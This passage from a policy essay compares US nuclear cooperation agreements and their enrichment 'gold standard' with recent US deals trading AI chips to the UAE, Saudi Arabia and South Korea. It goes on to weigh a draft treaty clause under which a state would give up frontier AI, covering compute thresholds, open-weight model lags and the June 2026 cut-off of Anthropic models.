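So far, demand for enrichment rights has spread more than enrichment plants have. Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand all signed agreements without a binding renunciation, and none has announced an enrichment plant. Not asking for a promise seems to have done little harm in countries that had no interest in enriching. The Saudi exception is more serious because it includes a possible American-built plant, and other governments could ask for the same. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, chose Saudi Arabia and South Korea, along with Turkey, as its case studies of potential proliferators.

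The main objection in principle to insisting on renunciation is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, writes in *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* (2026) that Obama's case-by-case policy confused partners about the criteria and looked to some like discrimination. The Saudis were hard to persuade to accept limits that other countries did not, even with the neighbouring UAE as an example.

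A universal rule would at least treat all new partners alike. US policy has been less uniform, as the agreements with Japan and Vietnam show, although Matthew Kroenig, a former Pentagon official, told the Atlantic Council that the United States had imposed it on "friends and enemies alike" (Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026)).

The best answer to the charge of discrimination is that no country has a right to American reactors, so the United States can set conditions on selling them. This answers the legal point but does little about the resentment. Squassoni also warns against relying on trust, because politics can change quickly while the enrichment process stays the same. She reports that Japanese experts, in private, often describe their country's fuel plants as an insurance policy. That is a fair warning about any trusted ally, but it also gives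 South Korea a reason to ask why Japan may keep its plants.

A truly equal solution would put every fuel plant under international control. American officials proposed this in 1946, and Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed a version in 2003. Neither plan succeeded. Cleary thinks internationally controlled plants never appear because they have no commercial advantage when fuel is easy to buy.

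In 1975 the US ambassador in Tehran reported that Iranians thought a regional reprocessing plant was a ridiculous idea for the Middle East and resented it as a way to control them. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger privately called the idea a "fraud". He worried that if a host expelled its foreign partner, the partner might not protest for fear of damaging other interests. The US could face the same problem with an American-run plant in Saudi Arabia, because the Saudis spend billions of dollars a year on American arms.

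### Russia, China and lost influence

Opponents of the standard say it sends buyers to Russia and China. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), 94 percent of the reactors that started construction in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. But most of these are in China, so the figure is weak evidence about exports. The IEA counted ten starts in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) counts a second start in Russia and none outside the two countries.

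Russia is the main rival abroad. Its state company Rosatom built 19 foreign reactors in the past decade, according to Chinascope, while the only Chinese Hualong One reactors operating outside China are two in Pakistan. In *Turning Rivals into Frenemies*, a 2020 memo for the academic network PONARS Eurasia, Adam Stulberg and Jonathan Darsey put Russia's share of the international market for building and operating reactors at over 60 percent.

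It is much less clear that American conditions caused this. The law firm Steptoe writes that Egypt and Turkey considered American reactors, balked at a permanent enrichment ban and went to Russia. But both already had American agreements without such a ban when they chose Russia, and Moscow agreed to finance most of the cost of their plants. American companies have not yet sold a reactor in India or Vietnam despite lenient terms, and the UAE chose a South Korean design after accepting the strictest terms.

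Financing and fuel services explain more of Russia's success in selling reactors than American conditions do. The IGCC, a University of California research institute, credits state-backed loans, quicker decisions and Russia's willingness to take back spent fuel. Miller and Volpe (2022), in *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, trace Russia's rise as a supplier to the end of the Cold War, when it came under more pressure to compete for influence. They add that an autocracy could protect its nuclear industry from opposition at home. Nephew acknowledges that American conditions may have complicated sales. But even if Washington dropped the gold standard, it would still have to match Russian loans.

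Russian terms may also be less lax than critics assume. In a memo, Stulberg and Darsey scored 102 American and Russian cooperation agreements on safeguards, transfers of weapons-related technology, fuel-cycle limits and re-export. American agreements were consistently strict. Nearly a quarter of Russian agreements scored in the bottom third and a fifth in the top third, but Russia had tightened its terms since 2010, including in agreements with Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Its weakest agreements were with Egypt, Iran and Syria. Stulberg and Darsey found no systematic "race to the bottom". However, the scores measure what the agreements require, not whether Moscow would enforce those terms against a useful partner. The memo also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the joint American-Russian pressure on buyers that it proposed now looks unlikely.

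The argument about influence is more persuasive than the one about lost sales. According to a 2017 Belfer Center brief on Miller's research, a smaller American share of the nuclear market leaves Washington with less trade to use as leverage. Taiwan in 1977 is the obvious example of that leverage. If a government is going to buy reactors anyway, an agreement with consent rights and no renunciation probably does more for non-proliferation than no agreement. That argument doesn't extend to enrichment. The Quincy Institute (2024), which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argued that meeting the crown prince's demands would not curb Saudi relations with China, because these rest on strong economic and other interests.

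A rule that all suppliers shared would remove most of the dilemma. After the discoveries in Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004, the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to bar enrichment sales to any country that lacked the technology and to make the Additional Protocol a condition of all nuclear sales. The group adopted looser criteria that covered only enrichment and reprocessing. That is partly why Washington tried to set the standard through its own agreements.

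### Whether to approve the Saudi deal

Supporters and critics of the Saudi agreement disagree mainly about what Riyadh would do without it. Jennifer Gordon, who directs the Atlantic Council's nuclear energy work, called the deal a victory for non-proliferation because the only question was whether the Saudis would work with the United States or with Russia or China. David Albright, a physicist who tracks nuclear programmes, worries more about Pakistan. JINSA's *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race* reports that he thinks American leverage over Saudi enrichment may be the least bad outcome.

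Pakistan is a plausible alternative partner for Saudi Arabia. The two countries signed a defence pact in 2025, and Pakistan has at least 170 nuclear weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. JINSA, a pro-Israel security institute in Washington, replies that the deal could itself start a wave of proliferation and that Albright may be too optimistic.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* rejects the agreement for a different reason, arguing that American industry can't deliver what it promises. The newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have reactor vessels and steam generators from South Korea. Centrus can make centrifuges but has little experience running them commercially. If that is right, an American-built plant in Saudi Arabia is a long way off, and so are many of the 12,500 jobs the industry expects.

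Several experts would approve the Saudi deal with changes. Robert Einhorn, who negotiated the 2015 agreement with South Korea, said the deal could strengthen ties with Riyadh and keep out Russia and China, but could increase the risk of proliferation without adequate constraints on enrichment (ZNetwork's *A Deal Without Safeguards*). Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks*, from October 2026, favours approval with safeguards.

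Nephew would require the Saudis to accept the Additional Protocol or a regional inspectorate if they enriched uranium. If they did not, Washington could tolerate lighter inspections and supply reactors with the sensitive technology sealed off. But inspectors would need the protocol at least as much in a country that says it has no enrichment plant.

Squassoni, who opposes the deal's enrichment option, lists conditions Congress could set before the agreement takes effect. One is a permanent Saudi renunciation of enrichment, which in practice would amount to rejecting the deal. Another is completion of the enrichment study. But under the text, which became public after she wrote, the study starts only when the agreement takes effect, so the two governments would have to renegotiate that part. Existing law would do little to deter a Saudi enrichment plant. Its main penalty for importing enrichment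 equipment without multilateral management of the plant is a cutoff of aid, and Saudi Arabia gets only about $5 million in economic aid.

Kroenig's proposal requires no change to the agreement. He thinks the study should conclude that the Saudis can rely on imported fuel. A president could then refuse consent, but that would not bind the next president. Steptoe points out that a large reactor takes at least seven years to build, so the reported ten-year wait after a negative study could end soon after the first reactor opened.

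The Additional Protocol looks like the most useful condition for Congress to pursue, because Riyadh could accept it without giving up the right to enrich. Squassoni argues that a Saudi government with little interest in weapons should not resist it.

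## What the United States has asked for in exchange for AI chips and models

The United States already trades access to AI chips for promises from foreign governments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have promised to protect the technology from diversion and to invest very large sums in the United States, and the UAE has agreed that American companies will operate data centres on its soil. South Korea needs no licence for the chips and has made no specific promises in exchange. The published documents do not bar any of the three from training its own frontier models.

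### What a state needs to build a frontier model

A government that wants its own frontier model needs chips, electricity, skilled staff and data. It can hire the staff if it pays enough, and it can collect or buy much of the data. The Gulf states have energy and money. Chips are harder to get because American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. Factories in Taiwan make them, but US export rules still apply because the chips depend on American technology. American companies also own most of the leading models and can refuse to serve a customer or to let a copy of a model leave the country.

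In October 2026 Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, announced plans with Nvidia for around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, as Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*. That is about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt, roughly the output of one large reactor, could power about 320,000 chips.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to Humain and to G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi. If each chip performs 2.5 quadrillion operations a second, and a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 35,000 chips could do 10^26 operations in about 33 days. Ten months earlier, American officials had chosen that amount of training computation as the threshold above which a closed model should need an export licence. The approval was therefore large enough for a serious attempt at a big model,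 though developers also use a lot of computing for experiments and for serving customers, and the leading American companies have many times more chips.

### The tiers of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule for chip sales, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including South Korea, could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Companies that met American security standards could get more, and a government could raise its cap by signing an agreement with Washington.

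The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the bargain as access for those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". The rule also covered the weights of advanced closed models, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, so an American company would have needed permission to install its best model in a Gulf data centre. A country in the middle group could still have trained any model it liked, but the cap on chips would have limited the size of its training runs.

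On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials complained that the rule treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier, much the same objection Jordan had made to the gold standard. On May 15, Trump announced a deal in Abu Dhabi with one of those countries, the United Arab Emirates.

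### The United Arab Emirates

G42 had to distance itself from China before it could get much from the United States. It had used Chinese equipment, and American officials feared that technology sold to it would reach Beijing. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. The following April, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the underlying agreement as setting binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Both governments were consulted on the agreement, and The New York Times reported that it included a commitment to remove Chinese equipment.

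The US and UAE governments made their own deal in May 2025. The main project was a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, built by G42, which at full size would use nearly as much power as the four Barakah reactors can produce. In the Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region. The computing was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", meaning very large cloud companies such as Microsoft and other providers that the governments accepted. The UAE promised to prevent diversion of the technology and to tighten checks on customers.

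According to the White House, the UAE also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) calls these "dual investments", and the UAE embassy puts the total Emirati commitment to the United States, across all industries, at $1.4 trillion. In return, the United States agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest there, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). Large investment pledges usually include money that investors would have spent anyway, so it is hard to judge how much extra the UAE agreed to invest to get the chips.

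The Commerce Department did not approve the 35,000 chips for G42 until November 2025, and Al Otaiba confirmed the first delivery in May 2026, a year after the deal. Meanwhile, G42 began piloting a monitoring system meant to show American officials, in real time, who is using its American chips. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, called it a "voluntary framework". The embassy claims that the system tracks every workload on the cluster, but the system's stated purpose is to catch users who violate American or Emirati law, and training a large model does not violate either country's law.

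In July 2026 the United States removed most of the remaining paperwork for exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, buy the chips without a licence. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries can do the same: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned Emirati companies don't qualify automatically. G42 and its cloud business, Core42, have the same access until April 6, 2027, unless Commerce decides otherwise. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it.

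The last condition, that G42 become a U.S. company, has no counterpart in the nuclear agreement, since Washington never asked the Emirati nuclear company to become American. The rule does not define what becoming a U.S. company would involve, and if G42 fails to do so, it only has to submit an application, which officials must decide within 30 days. But the condition gives the Commerce Department a fixed date on which to ask G42 for more.

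The new status was a political favour as well as a technical judgment. Officials cited the UAE's support in the war with Iran, its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and improvements to its export controls, which had worried Congress in 2009. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said the designation "sits oddly" with the UAE's absence from all four international groups that coordinate export controls, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

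The rule also promises a favourable review of chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. According to a CNBC report, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the rule and wanted Lutnick to testify about its risks to national security. There is no public evidence that MGX got this treatment in return for the investment, but the investment makes it harder to tell what the United States received for its chips.

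The UAE has kept building its own models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has released the Falcon series since 2023 for anyone to download. In September 2025, G42 and a state university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. None of these matched the best American models. But K2 Think shows that the UAE could still use Chinese software after removing Chinese hardware, and that a state can start from a downloadable model and need nothing from Washington except chips.

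The embassy's page calls the partnership "The 'Gold Standard' for Global AI Cooperation" and cites the 2009 nuclear agreement as part of the country's record. In nuclear cooperation, the phrase refers to the UAE's commitment to give up uranium enrichment. On AI, the UAE has accepted rules about who may use American technology but remains free to develop its own.

### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi AI deal came in the same week of November 2025 as the declaration on nuclear cooperation. Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed it on November 19, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'*. The State Department's description, quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), covers the supply of advanced chips, AI infrastructure, investment and "building national capabilities". So the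 American government has agreed in general terms to help the Saudis build up their own AI, although that last phrase could mean anything from training engineers to training models.

The Saudi promises are vaguer than the Emirati ones. The White House said the memorandum gave the kingdom access to leading American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", presumably China's. The Commerce Department made its chip approvals for Humain and G42 conditional on security and reporting requirements. The Saudi investment pledge had grown from $600 billion in May to almost $1 trillion, but it covers the whole economy, and neither government has said how much of it is for AI.

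On the day of Washington's approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as it could then import. Elon Musk also announced that his company xAI would partner with Humain on a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, which would hold around 160,000 chips by the power figure above. Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's upgrade in July 2026, so advanced chips going there still need a licence, even for an American company. The October plan with Nvidia has a first phase in late 2026 and larger deployments from mid-2027.

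Washington can therefore slow Humain down at each step. Jennifer Gavito, who writes for the policy centre of the pro-Israel group J Street, sees the easing of chip controls on the UAE and the Saudi nuclear agreement as parts of one effort to reassure Gulf allies and repair ties hurt by the war with Iran (Gavito 2026, *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*). If she is right, though, officials will be reluctant to use the licences to extract new promises.

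Saudi Arabia's own models are modest so far. In August 2025, Humain launched an Arabic chatbot that runs on ALLaM, a model that the state's data and AI authority began developing. ALLaM's main advantage is in Arabic, which is a good reason for a government to want its own model and doesn't require a frontier one.

### South Korea

South Korea gets American chips as a trusted ally. It was in the top tier under the 2025 rules, and its companies can now import advanced chips without a licence. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and to companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. That was more than seven times as many as Commerce approved for G42 the following month. No published condition limits what the buyers may train.

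The United States also depends on South Korea. Nvidia's chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory placed next to the processor, and two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply. If American officials threatened to withhold chips from South Korea, they would be threatening the firms that help make them. This gives South Korea leverage that the UAE and Saudi Arabia lack.

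South Korea has made large promises to Washington, but in exchange for things other than access to AI. Its $350 billion investment pledge was part of a deal on tariffs. In the November 2025 fact sheet, it also agreed not to discriminate against American companies in its rules for online platforms. The United States said it intended to give South Korea semiconductor tariffs no less favourable than those in any later deal with a comparable chip exporter. Like the UAE's equal-terms clause, this protects against a rival getting better terms, but it covers tariffs rather than access to AI.

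The South Korean government is meanwhile funding domestic models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, and gave them computing power and other support. It set them a target of reaching 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 it dropped Naver and NC AI. The ministry decided that Naver's model was not independent enough because it reused components from Alibaba's Qwen.

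South Korean officials have thus made independence a condition of public funding. The United States has not publicly objected, although the models South Korea funds could compete with the American ones it wants to sell. By contrast, it has refused South Korea the same kind of self-sufficiency in uranium for decades.

### Whether any deal limits a state's own models

| | What the United States granted | What the state promised | Published limit on its own models |
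|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Licence-free chips for the government, and for G42 and Core42 until April 2027 | Controls on diversion, customer checks, US-operated data centres, investment | None |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain in 2025, with more under licence | Security and reporting, protection from "foreign influence", investment | None |
| South Korea | Chips without a licence | Nothing specific to AI chips | None |

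The closest thing to a limit was the 2025 decision to reserve the Abu Dhabi campus for American and approved cloud companies. An Emirati laboratory without its own chips would have had to rent computing from one of them, and an American company could in principle refuse a customer who wanted to train a rival model. But nobody announced such a restriction, G42 was getting its own chips, and Emirati government agencies have been able to buy chips since July 2026.

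Some of the terms are not public. The announcements of the UAE partnership mention "joint commitments" without listing them all, and Commerce did not publish the full conditions on its approvals for G42 and Humain. A private promise about models is possible but seems unlikely, because all three governments have been open about developing models and American officials have praised their ambitions.

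These arrangements are also much easier to undo than a nuclear agreement. Commerce changed the UAE's status without advance notice, public comment or a delayed effective date, as export control law allows, and it could reverse the change the same way. The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium lasts until at least 2039 and is part of an agreement that Congress reviewed and that binds both sides. Chips go out of date within a few years, so an Emirati official planning a data centre needs a comparable assurance that supplies will continue, but has none.

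### The rules in late 2026

The administration planned to replace the tiers mainly by selling more. In July 2025 Trump ordered Commerce to set up an American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Approved packages can get diplomatic help and government finance. The stated aim was to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A country that buys a package can build on the models in it or develop others. Because Washington wants buyers to choose American technology over Chinese, it can ask less of them in return.

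Controls have returned in more targeted forms. The Commerce Department has largely limited its licence requirement for advanced chips to certain groups of countries and to companies with Chinese parents. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reported that guidance from May 2026 confirmed that these companies need a licence even for their operations outside those countries.

The administration has also been willing to allow sales of some powerful chips to China itself. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, began to consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). This makes it awkward to ask Abu Dhabi to keep American chips out of Chinese hands, though American officials can say that they want to choose which chips China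 gets.

The largest change since the tiers dealt with renting chips and took effect on November 19, 2026. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to use one over the internet in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future exports.

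Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. That is tiny compared with the Gulf projects, so G42 and Humain cannot take on a large Chinese AI developer as a customer without American permission. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

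The rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt there if the exporter reports the sales, so American operators get easier access than local ones, as in the UAE. The bureau also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their status under US export rules, a penalty that would hurt the UAE more than most.

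The administration used the same rule to formally abolish most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights, so American companies no longer face the prospect of needing that special licence to place a closed model abroad. The United States now regulates access to its chips more closely than the export of its models. The administration worries that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models with military uses, but the rule puts no comparable restriction on an Emirati, Saudi or South Korean company training a model for itself.

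Congress has little say in these deals. It gets 90 days to consider a reactor agreement, but the executive branch can license chip exports without asking Congress. In November 2026, amid turmoil at Nvidia after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, lawmakers from both parties pushed to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block some chip sales to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. The proposed Chip Security Act would require ways of checking where exported chips are. Neither bill would have the United States ask friendly governments to stop building their own models.

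## Could states be induced to give up their own frontier AI?

In an AI version of the gold standard, one government would promise not to train frontier models or hold copies of them, and another, in practice the United States, would promise it lasting access to its own models. No government is publicly known to have offered this. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes something closer to the opposite, an administration that kept the most powerful American models from its allies while criticising Europe for lacking a robust AI industry. Researchers have made proposals closer to this bargain, usually drawing on the nuclear treaties, but most would let a participating state keep its own developers.

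### What people have proposed

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), whose title echoes President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, sets out one of the fuller plans. Member states would hold their frontier developers to common safety standards. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, and all members would use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from building dangerous systems. The benefits might include subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power set aside for running them, or cash, and the receiving countries would have the main say in what they got. Members could expel a country that broke the rules, and that country would then lose its supply of frontier chips and software.

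Members could still build frontier models under the common rules, and only outsiders would have to go without them, so the plan resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than Article 7 of the UAE's agreement.

O'Keefe acknowledges several weak points. A country might collect chips or model weights as its share of the benefits and then leave. The benefits therefore have to be valuable to a member but of little use to one that leaves, and nobody has designed such benefits yet. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's technical aid fell short of what they were promised, and China may offer AI with fewer conditions. O'Keefe also doubts that governments would police their own military projects as strictly as they police companies.

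Other proposals offer different incentives. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty ideas, describes a plan by Trager and others for an international body that certifies which states meet AI standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal for a joint project, led by the United States and its allies, to build a model. Participating states would use the model over the internet or through a licensed company in their own country that held a copy.

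Some writers propose limits on AI that would apply to every state. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how such a treaty might end, since a permanent limit would forgo much of what AI could offer. It assumes that NATO's members and China sign and press other states to follow. A small state might find this easier to accept than the gold standard, because the leading countries would also be giving something up, whereas the UAE renounced enrichment while its supplier continued it.

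*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies more on threats. They expect the great powers to deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by being ready to sabotage each other's projects. That might restrain a rival, but it gives a friendly country no reason to forgo its own frontier AI.

The mildest version of the bargain requires no promise from other states. CNAS (2025) advised the US government to help other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they would want less frontier computing of their own.

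### A draft clause

None of these proposals contains a counterpart to Article 7 short enough to test. One might read:

> (1) The buyer shall not develop a frontier AI model, possess the weights of one, or operate a facility for developing one, in its territory or under its control elsewhere, and shall not permit anyone in its territory to do so. (2) A frontier AI model is one whose training, including the training of any model from which it derives, used more than 10^26 operations, or one that performs at least as well, on tests the parties have agreed, as the best model on public sale twelve months earlier. (3) The supplier shall give the buyer access to its country's frontier models as soon as they go on public sale, and shall not suspend that access unless the buyer has breached clause 1.

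Article 7 applies only within the UAE's borders, but this ban has to apply abroad too because a state can rent computing there. The figure of 10^26 operations comes from the January 2025 controls on closed models.

A state could download an open-weight model and train it further, as Emirati developers did with Alibaba's Qwen. How much this matters depends on how good open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly sold closed model first matched an open model's score on a broad index of ability. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap had widened to 93 days, because no better open model had followed.

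Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar comparison on its own general index. Two other teams looked only at hacking, where a lag may matter most to security officials: Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch, and the British government's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
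|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best at each time, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 months |

All of these lags are shorter than the twelve months in paragraph 2, so a state would breach the clause as soon as anyone on its soil downloaded one of the models. Its government would have to police downloads by every company and university, which is much harder than not building a centrifuge plant. The parties could exempt weights that anyone can download, but then a state that had renounced frontier AI could still have a model a few months behind the best, and could adapt and run it without permission. The promise would then restrict the buyer very little and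 be of little use to the supplier.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and argues that free models have made it pointless to debate access to the strongest ones. Some evidence from hacking supports this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. But six months is a long time for a defender who has the better model first, so "moot" seems too strong.

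Read literally, the clause forbids hosting an American model on the state's own soil, because somebody in the territory would possess the weights. To allow it, the parties would have to exempt copies that the supplier's company holds and controls, an arrangement much like a black-box enrichment plant. The state would get faster service and could keep its data at home. But its supply would be no more secure if the American company could switch the model off from abroad, and if the company could not, the state would in effect have its own frontier model.

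Seizing a model would also be easier to hide than seizing a centrifuge hall, because a spy could copy the weights and leave the original in place. Encryption and guarded hardware can make copying difficult, but the designers would have to defend the model against the government that polices the building.

A state might also train its own model and stay under the compute threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier, although that threshold had looked generous in early 2025. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June,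 according to the Chinese site Ifeng's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026).

The earlier estimate of 10^15 useful operations a second for each of G42's chips helps show what these thresholds mean in practice. The power figures assume 3.1 kilowatts per chip, as in Humain's plans.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power | Time on 35,000 chips |
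|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 12,900 | 40 megawatts | 33 days |
| 10^25 | 1,290 | 4 megawatts | 3 days |
| 10^24 | 129 | 0.4 megawatts | 8 hours |

These figures cover one successful run and exclude the experiments before it, which can use far more operations. A newcomer would also need more operations than Anthropic to reach the same level, because it would not know Anthropic's methods. A ban starting at 10^26 operations would still allow serious models, while one starting at 10^25 would require inspectors to look for 4-megawatt data centres, which are very common.

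In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Some of those agreements assume that researchers can safely publish better algorithms because governments will be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user replied that Anthropic's wording does not rule out that its very strongest models used more than 10^26. That is a fair correction, but a state could defeat the purpose of the clause without the very strongest model.

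This is why paragraph 2 includes a performance test, but that test has its own problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but notes that loss doesn't capture what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, when developers train it to write code or solve scientific problems. Inspectors would therefore need to test the finished model, which they can do only if they know it exists. The developer could also train it to do badly on the tests.

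The fourth state joins a shared project. It would comply with the clause if the project's computers were abroad and the state had no controlling stake, just as the UAE could own part of a European enrichment plant. Its engineers would work on a frontier model and its leaders could say they had helped build one, which might partly satisfy the desire for status that has driven South Korea's campaign on enrichment. But, as Iran found with Eurodif, a share in a project does not guarantee access to its output. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also calls for the project to resist espionage by states, some of which might be members.

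### The June 2026 cut-off

Paragraph 3 sets out the supplier's half of the bargain, which recent events have tested. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, now needed a licence for any use outside the United States or by any foreigner inside it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. They had already asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release, and they wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences.

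The order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1, after 19 days.

The order made no exception for allies. Britain and the European Union both asked for one, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* cited reports that Washington would not grant Britain's request. American and European officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but Washington made no commitment. Around the same time, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

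The cut-off was short, covered two models from one company, and had a real security worry behind it. A country that relied on Claude could have moved to another American model for three weeks. But if paragraph 3 had been in force, the United States would have broken it with every partner on the same day. American negotiators would surely insist on a national security exception, which would have covered June's order. With an exception that wide, the promise would give the buyer little more than the UAE's fuel clause did.

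AI companies have also cut off customers. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. Those customers had no agreement to rely on, and the US government approved of restricting Chinese access. But a treaty between governments would need some way to bind the companies that run the models.

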